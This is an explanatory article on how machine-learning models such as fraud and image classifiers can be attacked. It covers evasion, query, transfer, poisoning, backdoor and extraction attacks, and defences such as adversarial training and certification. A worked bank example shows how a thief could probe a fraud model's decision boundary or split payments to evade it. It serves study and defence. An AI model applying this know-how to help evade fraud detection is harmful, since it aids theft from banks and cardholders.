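# How Criminals Can Exploit Flaws in Black-Box AI Models

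## What makes a model a black box, and what an attacker wants from it

A black-box model turns inputs into answers by steps that people cannot see or cannot follow. Banks use such models to stop fraudulent card payments, email providers to filter spam, and security firms to recognise malicious software. Developers mostly build these models with machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the rules to past examples instead of a person writing them by hand. When such a model works well, somebody loses money and so has a reason to look for its weak points. The research field that studies attacks on these models is called adversarial machine learning.

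### Opaque models and closed models

People use "black box" in two senses and often confuse them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models that are proprietary. The complicated kind is opaque, because nobody can trace its decisions to reasons a person can follow, even with the code and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that then determine the model's answers). When a model is proprietary, it is closed to outsiders, who can see its inputs and outputs but not the rest, which is a trade secret.

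Either can occur without the other. Meta released the weights of its Llama language models, so anyone can download them and look at every number. IBM's *What is black box AI?* still lists Llama as a black box, because users cannot interpret what happens in the layers between input and output. This is because people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it. The weights of a large model are billions of numbers without labels.

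Models are opaque to different degrees, though. Researchers have found the internal steps that produce some behaviours of small networks, such as how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, picks the right name to finish a sentence that mentions two people. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as real progress but warns of a substantial gap between such cases and the reasoning or planning of the largest models. The models that companies now sell can still fairly be called opaque.

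COMPAS is the opposite case, a closed model that is probably not opaque. Courts in the United States use its score in parole and bail decisions, and the company behind it does not publish the formula. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin infers from its documentation that a person could follow the formula if the company released it, whereas publishing Llama did not make its decisions easier to follow.

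Closedness hinders outsiders, including criminals, while opacity hinders the owner, who may overlook a weakness or, as IBM points out, fail to notice that somebody has altered the model's behaviour. If a bank's fraud model is both closed and opaque, the bank has kept thieves from inspecting it but can't interpret the model itself.

Owners often argue that keeping a model secret stops criminals from gaming it, but Rudin doubts this. She thinks a system that people can game was most likely poorly designed, and that gaming a well-designed one would do no harm. For example, people should have to become more creditworthy to raise their credit scores. This seems right for credit scores but much less so for fraud. A thief can change the amount, time and shop of a fraudulent payment without making it legitimate, so a bank that published its fraud model could help him avoid detection.

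### A payment-fraud model

An imaginary bank handles 1,000,000 card payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. To build its model, the bank collects past payments, each with a label, "honest" or "fraud". In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to match its outputs to those labels as closely as it can. In the deployment stage, the bank runs the finished model on new payments, whose labels nobody knows yet.

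For each payment, the model produces a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher number means a closer resemblance to past fraud. The bank sets a threshold, say 0.80, and its system blocks every payment that scores above it. Suppose a payment of 50 dollars to an unfamiliar shop at three in the morning scores 0.60. As the amount rises, so does the score, until it crosses 0.80 and the decision changes from "approve" to "block". The payment at that amount lies on the decision boundary, the set of all inputs at which the decision changes. With only two features, such as amount and hour, one could draw the boundary as a line on paper, but a real model may use hundreds of features, too many to draw.

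The bank's model catches 90% of fraud and blocks 1% of honest payments. Each month, it catches 900 frauds, misses 100, and blocks 9,990 of 999,000 honest payments. Only about one in twelve of the 10,890 blocked payments is a fraud. The bank tolerates the 100 misses because a lower threshold would catch more fraud but also block more honest payments.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The model decides correctly on 98.99% of payments, but one that approved every payment would be correct on 99.9% and catch no fraud.

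### Exploitable flaws, and failures that look like them

An exploitable flaw is a weakness that an adversary can trigger deliberately and profitably. The bank's model already misses 100 frauds a month, but a thief who gets through once by luck has learned nothing he can use again. Suppose each attempt costs him 30 dollars, for the stolen card number and his trouble, and a payment that passes brings him goods worth 200 dollars. If one attempt in ten passes, he takes in an average of 20 dollars per attempt and loses 10. If he finds a kind of payment that passes half the time, he takes in 100 and clears 70. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but in the second he can choose payments that the model misses more often.

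A model can be wrong without anyone attacking it. Rudin recounts that during the 2018 California wildfires, a model from the firm BreezoMeter rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, does not cover this kind of error.

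An ordinary error can become an exploitable flaw, however. Rudin also describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which marks the type of machine and has no medical content. This is an ordinary error while everybody involved wants a correct diagnosis. But if an insurer pays out on the model's reading, anyone who can put a word on an image may be able to exploit it.

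Drift is a change in the data after training. When shoppers change their habits or a hospital buys new X-ray equipment, a model that fitted the old data does worse on the new. This change is unintentional and usually benefits no one. However, the common remedy, retraining on fresh data, can give attackers an opening. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk in detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can cause the detector to miss a real attack later.

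A software bug is a place where code does something its programmer did not intend. If a payment server skips the fraud check whenever the amount field is empty, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. A model with an exploitable flaw may have no such line, because its code can run exactly as it should while the flaw is in the weights that training produced. AI systems can have both kinds of flaw, but Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platforms to ordinary cybersecurity. The distinction matters most for repair, because flaws in a model are hard to rule out. Cryptographers can prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. People therefore trust most defences only because they appear to work, and a new attack can show that they don't.

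### What the attacker wants

The NIST taxonomy divides AI systems into two classes. Predictive models assign a label or a number to an input, as the bank's model does. Generative models, including the large language models behind chatbots, produce new content such as text or images. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: to violate the system's integrity, to break down its availability, or to compromise privacy.

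An attack on integrity makes the model give the answers the attacker wants. At the bank, the model might catch 800 frauds a month instead of 900. Overall accuracy would fall from 98.99% to 98.98%, so an owner who watched only that figure would not notice the attack.

An availability attack keeps other people from using the system promptly and reliably. If an attacker drove the share of wrongly blocked honest payments from 1% to 10%, the bank would turn away 99,900 honest payments a month. It would have to raise the threshold or switch the model off, and either change would make it easier for fraud to get through. Some availability attacks don't affect the model's decisions but use inputs that take a lot of computation to process, which slows the model and increases its electricity use.

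An attack on privacy extracts information, either about the people in the training data or about the model itself.

Attacks on integrity and availability manipulate a model's performance. A privacy attack by itself changes no decision, so the bank would still catch its 900 frauds and wrongly block its 9,990 honest payments. But some privacy attacks help an attacker prepare to manipulate the model, because a thief who has rebuilt a copy of the bank's model can practise on the copy. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

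### What the attacker can touch and what he knows

Security researchers describe an adversary with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can touch and can afford. For the "can touch" part Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, which translate to the bank as follows:

- **Training data control:** the attacker adds or alters some of the payments on which the bank trains.
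- **Model control:** he changes the weights themselves, for instance as a dishonest supplier.
- **Testing data control:** he shapes the new payment that the finished model will score.
- **Source code control:** he tampers with the training code or with a library that it depends on.
- **Query access:** he submits payments and sees the response.
- **Label limit:** he can get payments into the training data but cannot decide whether the bank labels them "honest" or "fraud".

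Unlike the other items on the list, the label limit restricts the attacker rather than giving him power. It is included because many real attackers face it. The list for generative models is shorter but has a new item, resource control (the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works).

The taxonomy separately grades the attacker's knowledge in three levels. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, weights and training data. With black-box access, he can send the model inputs and see its answers, but he cannot see its weights, code or training data. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as that of a former employee who remembers which features the bank's model uses but has no copy of the weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they go through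 the interfaces that ordinary customers use. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and researchers study them mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.

Even black-box access varies in richness. Some services return the score itself. A thief at a checkout learns only whether the payment went through.

Auditors use these terms slightly differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the model and puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that white-box access typically excludes training data. So if a developer releases a model's weights but keeps its training data private, anyone who downloads the model has white-box access by the auditors'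 definition but grey-box access by NIST's. NIST's stricter definition suits security better because attackers also tamper with training data.

Someone can have any of these levels of access without understanding the model. A person with every weight of an opaque model may have no idea why it blocked a payment, but he can still compute how the score would change if the amount were slightly lower. That may be enough for an attacker. Defenders can benefit from the weights too, and Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss failures that inspecting the weights could help them find.

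The table places the main kinds of attack by the stage at which they happen and the access they need.

| Kind of attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge (altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it) | Deployment | Control of the input; white-box access | Integrity |
| Query attack (evasion that uses the target's own answers as a guide) | Deployment | Control of the input; black-box access | Integrity |
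| Transfer attack (evasion worked out on a stand-in model) | Deployment | Control of the input; a stand-in model; few queries to the target, or none | Integrity |
| Model extraction (rebuilding a model from its answers) | Deployment | Black-box access | Privacy |
| Data poisoning (adding or altering training data) | Training | Control of part of the training data | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor (planted behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) | Training, then deployment | Control of part of the training data, of the weights or of the code; later, control of an input | Mainly integrity |
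| Prompt injection (text that a language model takes as an instruction against its operator's intention) | Deployment | Query access, or control of something the model reads | Any of the three, or misuse |

An attacker can do most of what these rows describe without breaking in. A customer of the bank already controls his own payments and sees whether they pass, and if the bank retrains on recent transactions, he also supplies a little of its training data. Backdoors require the most work because the attacker usually has to act twice, once before the model exists and again when it is in use. The taxonomy omits how much money and effort each attack takes, although these decide whether a weakness is worth exploiting.

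## How altered inputs deceive a trained model

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input until the trained model misjudges it, without altering the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and in 2004 two teams showed that such inputs exist for the simple linear classifiers used in spam filters. There was little research on the subject until 2013, when Szegedy's and Biggio's teams independently worked out how to compute such inputs for neural networks. Szegedy's team called them adversarial examples.

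### The attacker's objective

Let x be an input, y its true class and f(x) the model's answer. The attacker wants a change δ, chosen from a permitted set S, that makes the model wrong about x + δ while the true class remains y. Research on images usually defines S by limiting the size of δ. A common limit, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, lets each pixel value move by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, or about 3% of the range.

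"Wrong or right" is a poor guide for a search, because most small changes leave the decision as it was and so give no hint of where to go next. Attackers therefore usually work with the loss L, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is high when the model gives the true class a low probability, and it responds to even a tiny change in the input. The objective of evasion is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S, while the true class of x + δ stays y.

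If the loss rises far enough, the model's decision changes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. The two are the same when there are only two classes, such as "honest" and "fraud", but they differ in a face check, where an impostor needs to pass as one specific customer.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, so he can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient contains one number per feature, which is the rate at which the loss rises when that feature increases and the others stay fixed. Training uses nearly the same calculation, except that the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. Any standard machine-learning library can do both calculations.

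Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(gradient)

The method changes every feature by the same amount ε, increasing it if its gradient is positive and decreasing it if its gradient is negative. It ignores the size of each gradient because this kind of limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing a feature by less than ε.

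A single step takes little computation but is imprecise, because the gradient describes the loss at x and the best direction may be different a little further on. Projected gradient descent, which Madry's team developed a few years later, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any feature that has passed its limit back to that limit. Attacks of this kind rarely fail against an undefended network. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them once a set of strong attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

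### How small changes add up

The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score p between 0 and 1. The total is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

A hypothetical model scores scanned cheques and flags any above 0.50 as forged. It has 100 features, each the brightness of one patch of the cheque on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.2 or −0.2. A forged cheque scores 0.80, so its log-odds are ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386. The forger darkens every patch with a positive weight by 0.1 and lightens the rest by 0.1. Each change lowers the log-odds by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so all 100 together lower them by 2.0, to −0.614. The score falls to about 0.35, and the cheque passes as genuine.

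If the model had only 10 such features, the same change to each would lower the log-odds by 0.2, to 1.186. The score would be about 0.77, so the model would still flag the cheque. The forger would need to change 70 features by this amount to avoid the flag.

In general, if n features have weights of average size m and each moves by ε, the log-odds shift by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to n, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. An ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large shift.

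The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If dirt on the scanner moved each of the 100 patches by 0.1 up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the log-odds would typically shift by about 0.2 instead of 2.0. This is why a model can handle noisy inputs well and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested altered images on a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in whichever direction most increased the model's error, it misclassified 99%, though people can still read digits altered that much.

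### Why adversarial examples exist

For a logistic model the arithmetic above is the whole explanation. Deep networks are more complicated, and researchers still disagree about them.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks misread altered inputs because engineers build the networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Their main evidence was that a one-step attack designed for linear models also worked on networks that aren't linear. One of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This result was hard to reconcile with an older view, recounted in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered among ordinary inputs, like the rational numbers among the reals. A single crude step would be unlikely to land in a rare pocket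 nine times out of ten, and later work found that adversarial examples fill dense regions.

The linear account also has problems. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave as a different linear model in each region of the input space. If local linearity were the cause, an input and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different ones, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the account, but not the looser claim that many small effects can add up, which doesn't require the weights to stay constant as the input changes.

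*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the data. It suggests that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice and a tiny change can reverse. A model trained only for accuracy will use them because they help. In one experiment, the researchers altered images so that a model misread each one, for example a dog as a cat, and then deliberately relabelled the altered dog "cat". A new model trained only on these images did well on ordinary, unaltered test images, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats. This would also explain why an input that fools one model often fools another trained on similar data. But it doesn't explain what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs", which come from quirks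 in one particular set of weights and don't use such features.

A third group of explanations appeals to geometry. In a space with very many dimensions, most points of any region that takes up less than half the space lie close to its edge, so a small push carries them out. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review a theorem of this kind by Shafahi's team. For images with n pixel values and a mean squared change of γ, the probability that an image is misclassified already or has an adversarial example nearby is at least

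1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)),

where U is the highest density that the image's class reaches anywhere in the space. If U stays bounded, the probability approaches 1 as n grows, and no classifier can escape.

But U does not seem to stay bounded. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took the same pictures at several resolutions and found that each class's share of the space shrank exponentially as resolution rose. U then grows exponentially, and the bound may guarantee nothing. Attacks still got easier at higher resolution, needing less distortion to succeed equally often. The effect the theorem predicts is therefore real even though its assumptions fail, and the researchers leave open whether geometry or network design causes it. Targeted attacks needed modestly more distortion, and this difference also shrank as resolution rose, which is a concern for face checks.

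Salvatore and colleagues studied the geometry of the models instead of the data. They estimated how many independent directions of variation there are among the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. The estimate was about 10 for real photographs of a class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network. The images that the network would confidently classify as "cat" therefore nearly fill the space of possible images, and every picture of a dog has one close by. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower figures, but this is a correlation, and robustness might lower the figure rather than result from it.

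Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another possible explanation: superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. They also state that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. More than one of these explanations could be true, and an attacker doesn't need to know any of them. They matter more to the model's owner because, if Ilyas and colleagues are right, the fragile patterns are useful, and a model trained not to use them will make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

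### Edits that must leave the fraud working

Any combination of pixel values is still an image, but for payments and programs, the permitted set S must contain only edits that somebody can carry out and that leave the crime intact. Vassilev and colleagues describe two research teams that tried image-style attacks on detectors of malicious network traffic, phishing and similar threats. The results were often infeasible because the features of real traffic depend on one another, and altering them separately produces traffic that cannot exist. Pierazzi's team explained a further difficulty with malware. An attacker who knows which feature values would pass the detector still has to write a program that has those values and works as malware. The team managed this for Android malware.

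At the imaginary bank, a thief can choose the amount, the shop and the hour, but he can't change the cardholder's past purchases or the age of the account. Some features also change together. For example, halving the amount halves its ratio to the customer's average. If he controls only 10 of 100 features, then, like the forger with 10 patches, he will do little to deceive the model with small changes.

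Unlike the forger, however, he can make large changes, because nobody will compare his payment with an original. If he can move each of his 10 features by 1.0 instead of 0.1, and the weights are again 0.2, the log-odds fall by the same 2.0. But he still has to make a profit, and each attempt costs him 30 dollars. If he cuts his purchases from 200 dollars to 50 and half of them pass, he takes in 25 dollars per attempt on average and loses 5. He needs more than 60% of the smaller purchases to pass to make a profit.

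Images can have feasible sets too. Sharif's team printed spectacle frames that misled a face recogniser, and Eykholt's team put black and white stickers on road signs. Both teams were limited to changes that a person can make to a real object and that still work at different distances, from different angles and in different lighting. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) dropped the size limit. They used an image editor to change the background, the weather or the colour of a surface, and a second model to check that the main subject was the same and the edit was plausible. Classifiers failed on many of the edited images, which had changed far more than a limit of 8/255 would allow.

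### Hard cases for the definition

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three ways researchers apply the condition that the true class stays the same. Under "prediction change", the attack succeeds if the model's answer for the altered input differs from its answer for the original. Under "corrupted instance", the new answer must differ from the true class of the original. Under "error region", it must differ from the true class of the altered input. For an accurate model and a tiny change, the three definitions nearly always give the same result.

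These versions of the condition can disagree even within the usual size limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. If a picture of a horse has stopped looking like a horse, a model that gives another answer may well be right. That answer still counts as a successful attack under the first two versions of the condition, but not under "error region".

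A thief with a stolen but genuine card might make a typical purchase. The true class is "fraud", because the cardholder didn't agree to it, but the model approves the payment. Nobody has altered anything, so δ is zero and the error is one of the bank's 100 ordinary misses. It would be evasion if the thief had first studied the cardholder's habits and chosen the shop and amount to match, even though the payment itself could be identical. If none of the bank's features reflect the cardholder's consent, retraining on them won't separate this fraud from an honest purchase.

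A mask or a deepfake (a synthetic image or video of a person) shown to a face check exceeds any limit on the size of the change, because the attacker has replaced nearly every pixel. Vassilev and colleagues still count such attempts as evasion, which works if a feasible set replaces the size limit, because the person behind the mask is still an impostor. But this depends on the model's task. If the task is to identify the face shown, and the deepfake is a good one, a model that outputs the victim's name is correct. The failure is then in the check that a live person is in front of the camera, or in the lack of such a check.

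A fraudster can also evade a model by splitting a payment. Suppose a 200-dollar purchase would score above the bank's threshold of 0.80, while a 50-dollar purchase from the same shop scores 0.60. The fraudster makes four payments of 50 dollars instead. Each is still fraudulent, is a feasible edit of the original, and passes, so this meets the definition of evasion, and it requires no gradient. But the split turns one input into four. A definition that compares x with x + δ doesn't cover that change, and a model that scores every payment separately doesn't account for it. The bank could add a feature that counts recent payments on the card, which would help more here than making the model less sensitive to small changes.

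### Adversarial training and its price

Most robust models come from adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of examples, the developer runs an attack against the current version of the model, keeps the correct labels on the altered examples, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. The next batch faces an attack on the new weights. With θ for the weights, the aim is:

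minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's objective from above, and the outer minimum is the developer's reply to it.

In the first practical version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error stayed between 86% and 91%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel. Later developers switched to training on many-step attacks, which are harder to resist and require much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

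Researchers usually measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. They cannot try every δ, so they run a fixed set of strong attacks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with models not trained to resist attacks. The table gives the most robust model on each of three standard image collections. It also gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy across the robust models that could be compared with an undefended model of exactly the same architecture.

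| Image collection | Permitted change per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any undefended model | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

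Bunzel published these comparisons in July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The gap to the best undefended model overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, since some of those models have better architectures or more training data, so the last column is a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model still misclassifies about one in sixteen ordinary images, compared with one in two hundred for the best undefended model. It also misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack.

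More computing power will probably not make models fully robust to altered inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and extrapolated from the results. They predict that accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, will level off near 90%, which is about how well people do on the same images. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

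These percentages don't apply to fraud detection, where the features and the feasible edits are different, but the bank example can still illustrate the trade-off. If a more robust model wrongly blocked 2% of honest payments instead of 1%, the bank would turn away another 9,990 of them a month. The bank faces only 1,000 frauds a month, so the more robust model might well be the worse choice unless attackers were heavily exploiting the old one.

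There are easier ways to make a model look robust. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error with rewards, which left the gradients small and erratic. A small network's accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack rose from 5% to 56%, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points. But adversarial examples made on a conventionally trained model still fooled the new one. The bad inputs were still there, though harder to find by following the gradient, and an attacker can find them without the target's gradient or weights. Combining the method with adversarial training gave better results, though under one strong attack the combination reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 25% for adversarial training alone in the same setting.

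### Guarantees and their limits

Two methods offer a proof that no change in a stated set will alter the model's answer.

Randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer's team proposed and Cohen's team improved, wraps an existing classifier in noise. The owner makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common class and p₂ that of the runner-up. Then no change can alter the answer if its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features) is below the certified radius

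R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof works because a small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote shares only by a limited amount.

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a change of 8/255 to every one of them has a length of about 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover the limit in the table. More noise would enlarge the radius if the vote stayed as lopsided, but noisier copies are harder to classify, so accuracy drops. The owner can only estimate p₁ from a sample, by running the model a great many times for each input, and there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues add that the method typically certifies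 only some of the test inputs. The method suits payments poorly because Gaussian noise makes little sense for a feature like the type of shop.

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to cover every input in S at once. For the cheque model, the proof takes one line. The weights have a total size of 100 × 0.2 = 20, so a change of at most ε per patch can lower the log-odds by at most 20ε. The forged cheque starts at 1.386, so no change below 0.069 per patch can get it past the model. A deep network has no such formula because its neurons switch on and off as the input varies, and with k neurons that can switch, there may be as many as 2^k combinations to examine. Reluplex, an early verifier, could handle only small networks. Its successors handle larger ones by tracking the range of values that each layer can produce, but if those ranges are too wide, the verifier may be unable to prove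 that a safe model is safe. The main obstacle is still the amount of computation required, and the tools support only certain mathematical operations.

Developers may also be unable to find a robust model even when one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem about learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and enough data would identify it, yet no algorithm of a certain broad type can find it efficiently. The theorem concerns constructed problems, so it may not apply to fraud detection.

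Either kind of proof holds only for the specified set S. If the bank's engineers verify their model against small changes to a single payment, the proof does not cover the fraudster who makes four payments of 50 dollars.

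## Why a secret model can still be attacked

Most of the attacks described so far follow the gradient of the loss, which an attacker can compute exactly only if he has the model's weights. An owner who can't make a model robust may therefore try to protect it by hiding it. The argument for secrecy runs as follows:

1. To find a flaw in a model, an attacker must know its internals (its weights, code or training data).
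2. Secrecy withholds the internals from him.
3. So secrecy protects the model.

An attacker can target a model without access to its internals by querying it, practising on a different model, or building a copy from its answers.

### Query attacks

A query attack uses the target model's answers to guide the search for an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack score-based if the model returns its scores, and decision-based if it returns only the final decision.

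With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences. He raises one feature by a small amount h and notes the score, then lowers it by h from its original value and notes the score again. The rate at which the score changes with that feature is roughly

(score after raising − score after lowering) / 2h.

The forger in the previous section needed to know which of the cheque model's 100 weights were positive. He can find out by changing his cheque, which scores 0.80, and checking the new score. If brightening one patch by 0.3 raises the score to 0.81 and darkening it by 0.3 lowers it to 0.79, the weight for that patch is positive. He repeats this for each of the 100 features, which takes 200 queries. He then knows the sign of every weight and can bring the score down to 0.35 as before, without having seen the weights themselves.

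Estimating a gradient this way takes many queries when the input is large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient would take 301,056 queries, and a deep network's gradient changes with the input, so one estimate isn't enough. Attackers avoid this by not estimating the full gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) allowed it 500 queries per image against an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 images, with the usual limit of 8/255. It fooled the classifier on about 74% of the images, although one finite-difference gradient for such an image would take 6,144 queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

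An attacker who sees only the model's decisions has less information, so he looks for the decision boundary first. Suppose the imaginary bank approves a payment of 1 dollar to a certain shop and blocks one of 1,025 dollars. The thief tries 513 dollars, halfway between, and learns which half contains the boundary. Each query halves the remaining range, so 10 queries shrink it from 1,024 dollars to 1 dollar. This assumes that the boundary doesn't move while he probes, which is doubtful if one of the model's features counts recent payments on the card.

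Most query attacks begin with a binary search like this one, as Zimmer and Karame point out. For images, the attacker searches between the picture he wants misread and another picture that the model already puts in a different class. Once he finds a point on the boundary, he submits small random variations of it and notes which side each falls on. From these results he can estimate which way the boundary faces, and so how to move closer to the original picture without crossing back. HopSkipJump, a well-known decision-based attack, works roughly like this. An older method, the Boundary Attack, moved along the boundary at random and needed more queries.

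A success rate for such an attack means little unless the size of the change is also reported, because the attacker starts from a picture that the model already classifies the way he wants. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) ran HopSkipJump on 100 photographs against a standard network, with about 500 queries per photograph. The attack succeeded on all of them, but the largest pixel change in each one averaged 36% of the brightness range, more than ten times the 8/255 limit. Anyone comparing the two pictures would notice a change that large, but a thief who alters a payment doesn't need to worry about that.

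### Transfer attacks

An attacker can also prepare an attack without querying the target model. In a transfer attack, he develops an adversarial example on his own surrogate model, which he can inspect, and then submits it to the target. The attack succeeds if both models make the same mistake.

The cheque example shows roughly how similar the forger's model must be to the target. Suppose he trains his own logistic model on cheques he has collected, and the signs of its weights match the target's on 90 of the 100 patches. He then changes every patch by 0.1 in the direction that lowers his own model's log-odds. In the target, 90 of these changes lower the log-odds and 10 raise them, each by 0.02. The log-odds fall by 1.6, from 1.386 to −0.214, and the cheque passes. With 80 matches they would fall by only 1.2, and the target would still flag the cheque. He needs at least 85 matches for changes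 of 0.1 to work, though with 80 he could succeed by changing each patch by 0.2. If only 50 signs matched, the effects would cancel out whatever the size of the changes.

Models trained on similar data tend to be similar because they learn from the same patterns. If those patterns include the fragile but useful ones that Ilyas and colleagues described, models built by separate developers will share a weakness. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which different models learned decision boundaries that partly coincide. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team found single small changes that each cause errors on most images, and these also worked on networks of other designs. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites a finding by Tramèr's team that the adversarial examples which transfer can fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions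 such regions have, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap.

An experiment by Zimmer and Karame suggests how much shared training data matters. They attacked groups of seven networks that decide jointly, using images crafted on ten surrogates with various designs. When all seven networks had trained on the full set of images, the group classified almost none of the attacked images correctly. When each had trained on a separate portion, the group classified 63% correctly. But it was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 86% compared with 96%, and networks trained on less data differ in other ways too, so shared data may not explain the whole effect.

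*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison. It reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests them under the same conditions. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50, a common image network, as the surrogate. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the limit in the earlier examples. The table gives success rates for some of these attacks. VGG-16 is similar in design to the surrogate, while ViT, a vision transformer, is very different. The last two columns are for defended models, one with adversarial training and one that first cleans each image with an image generator.

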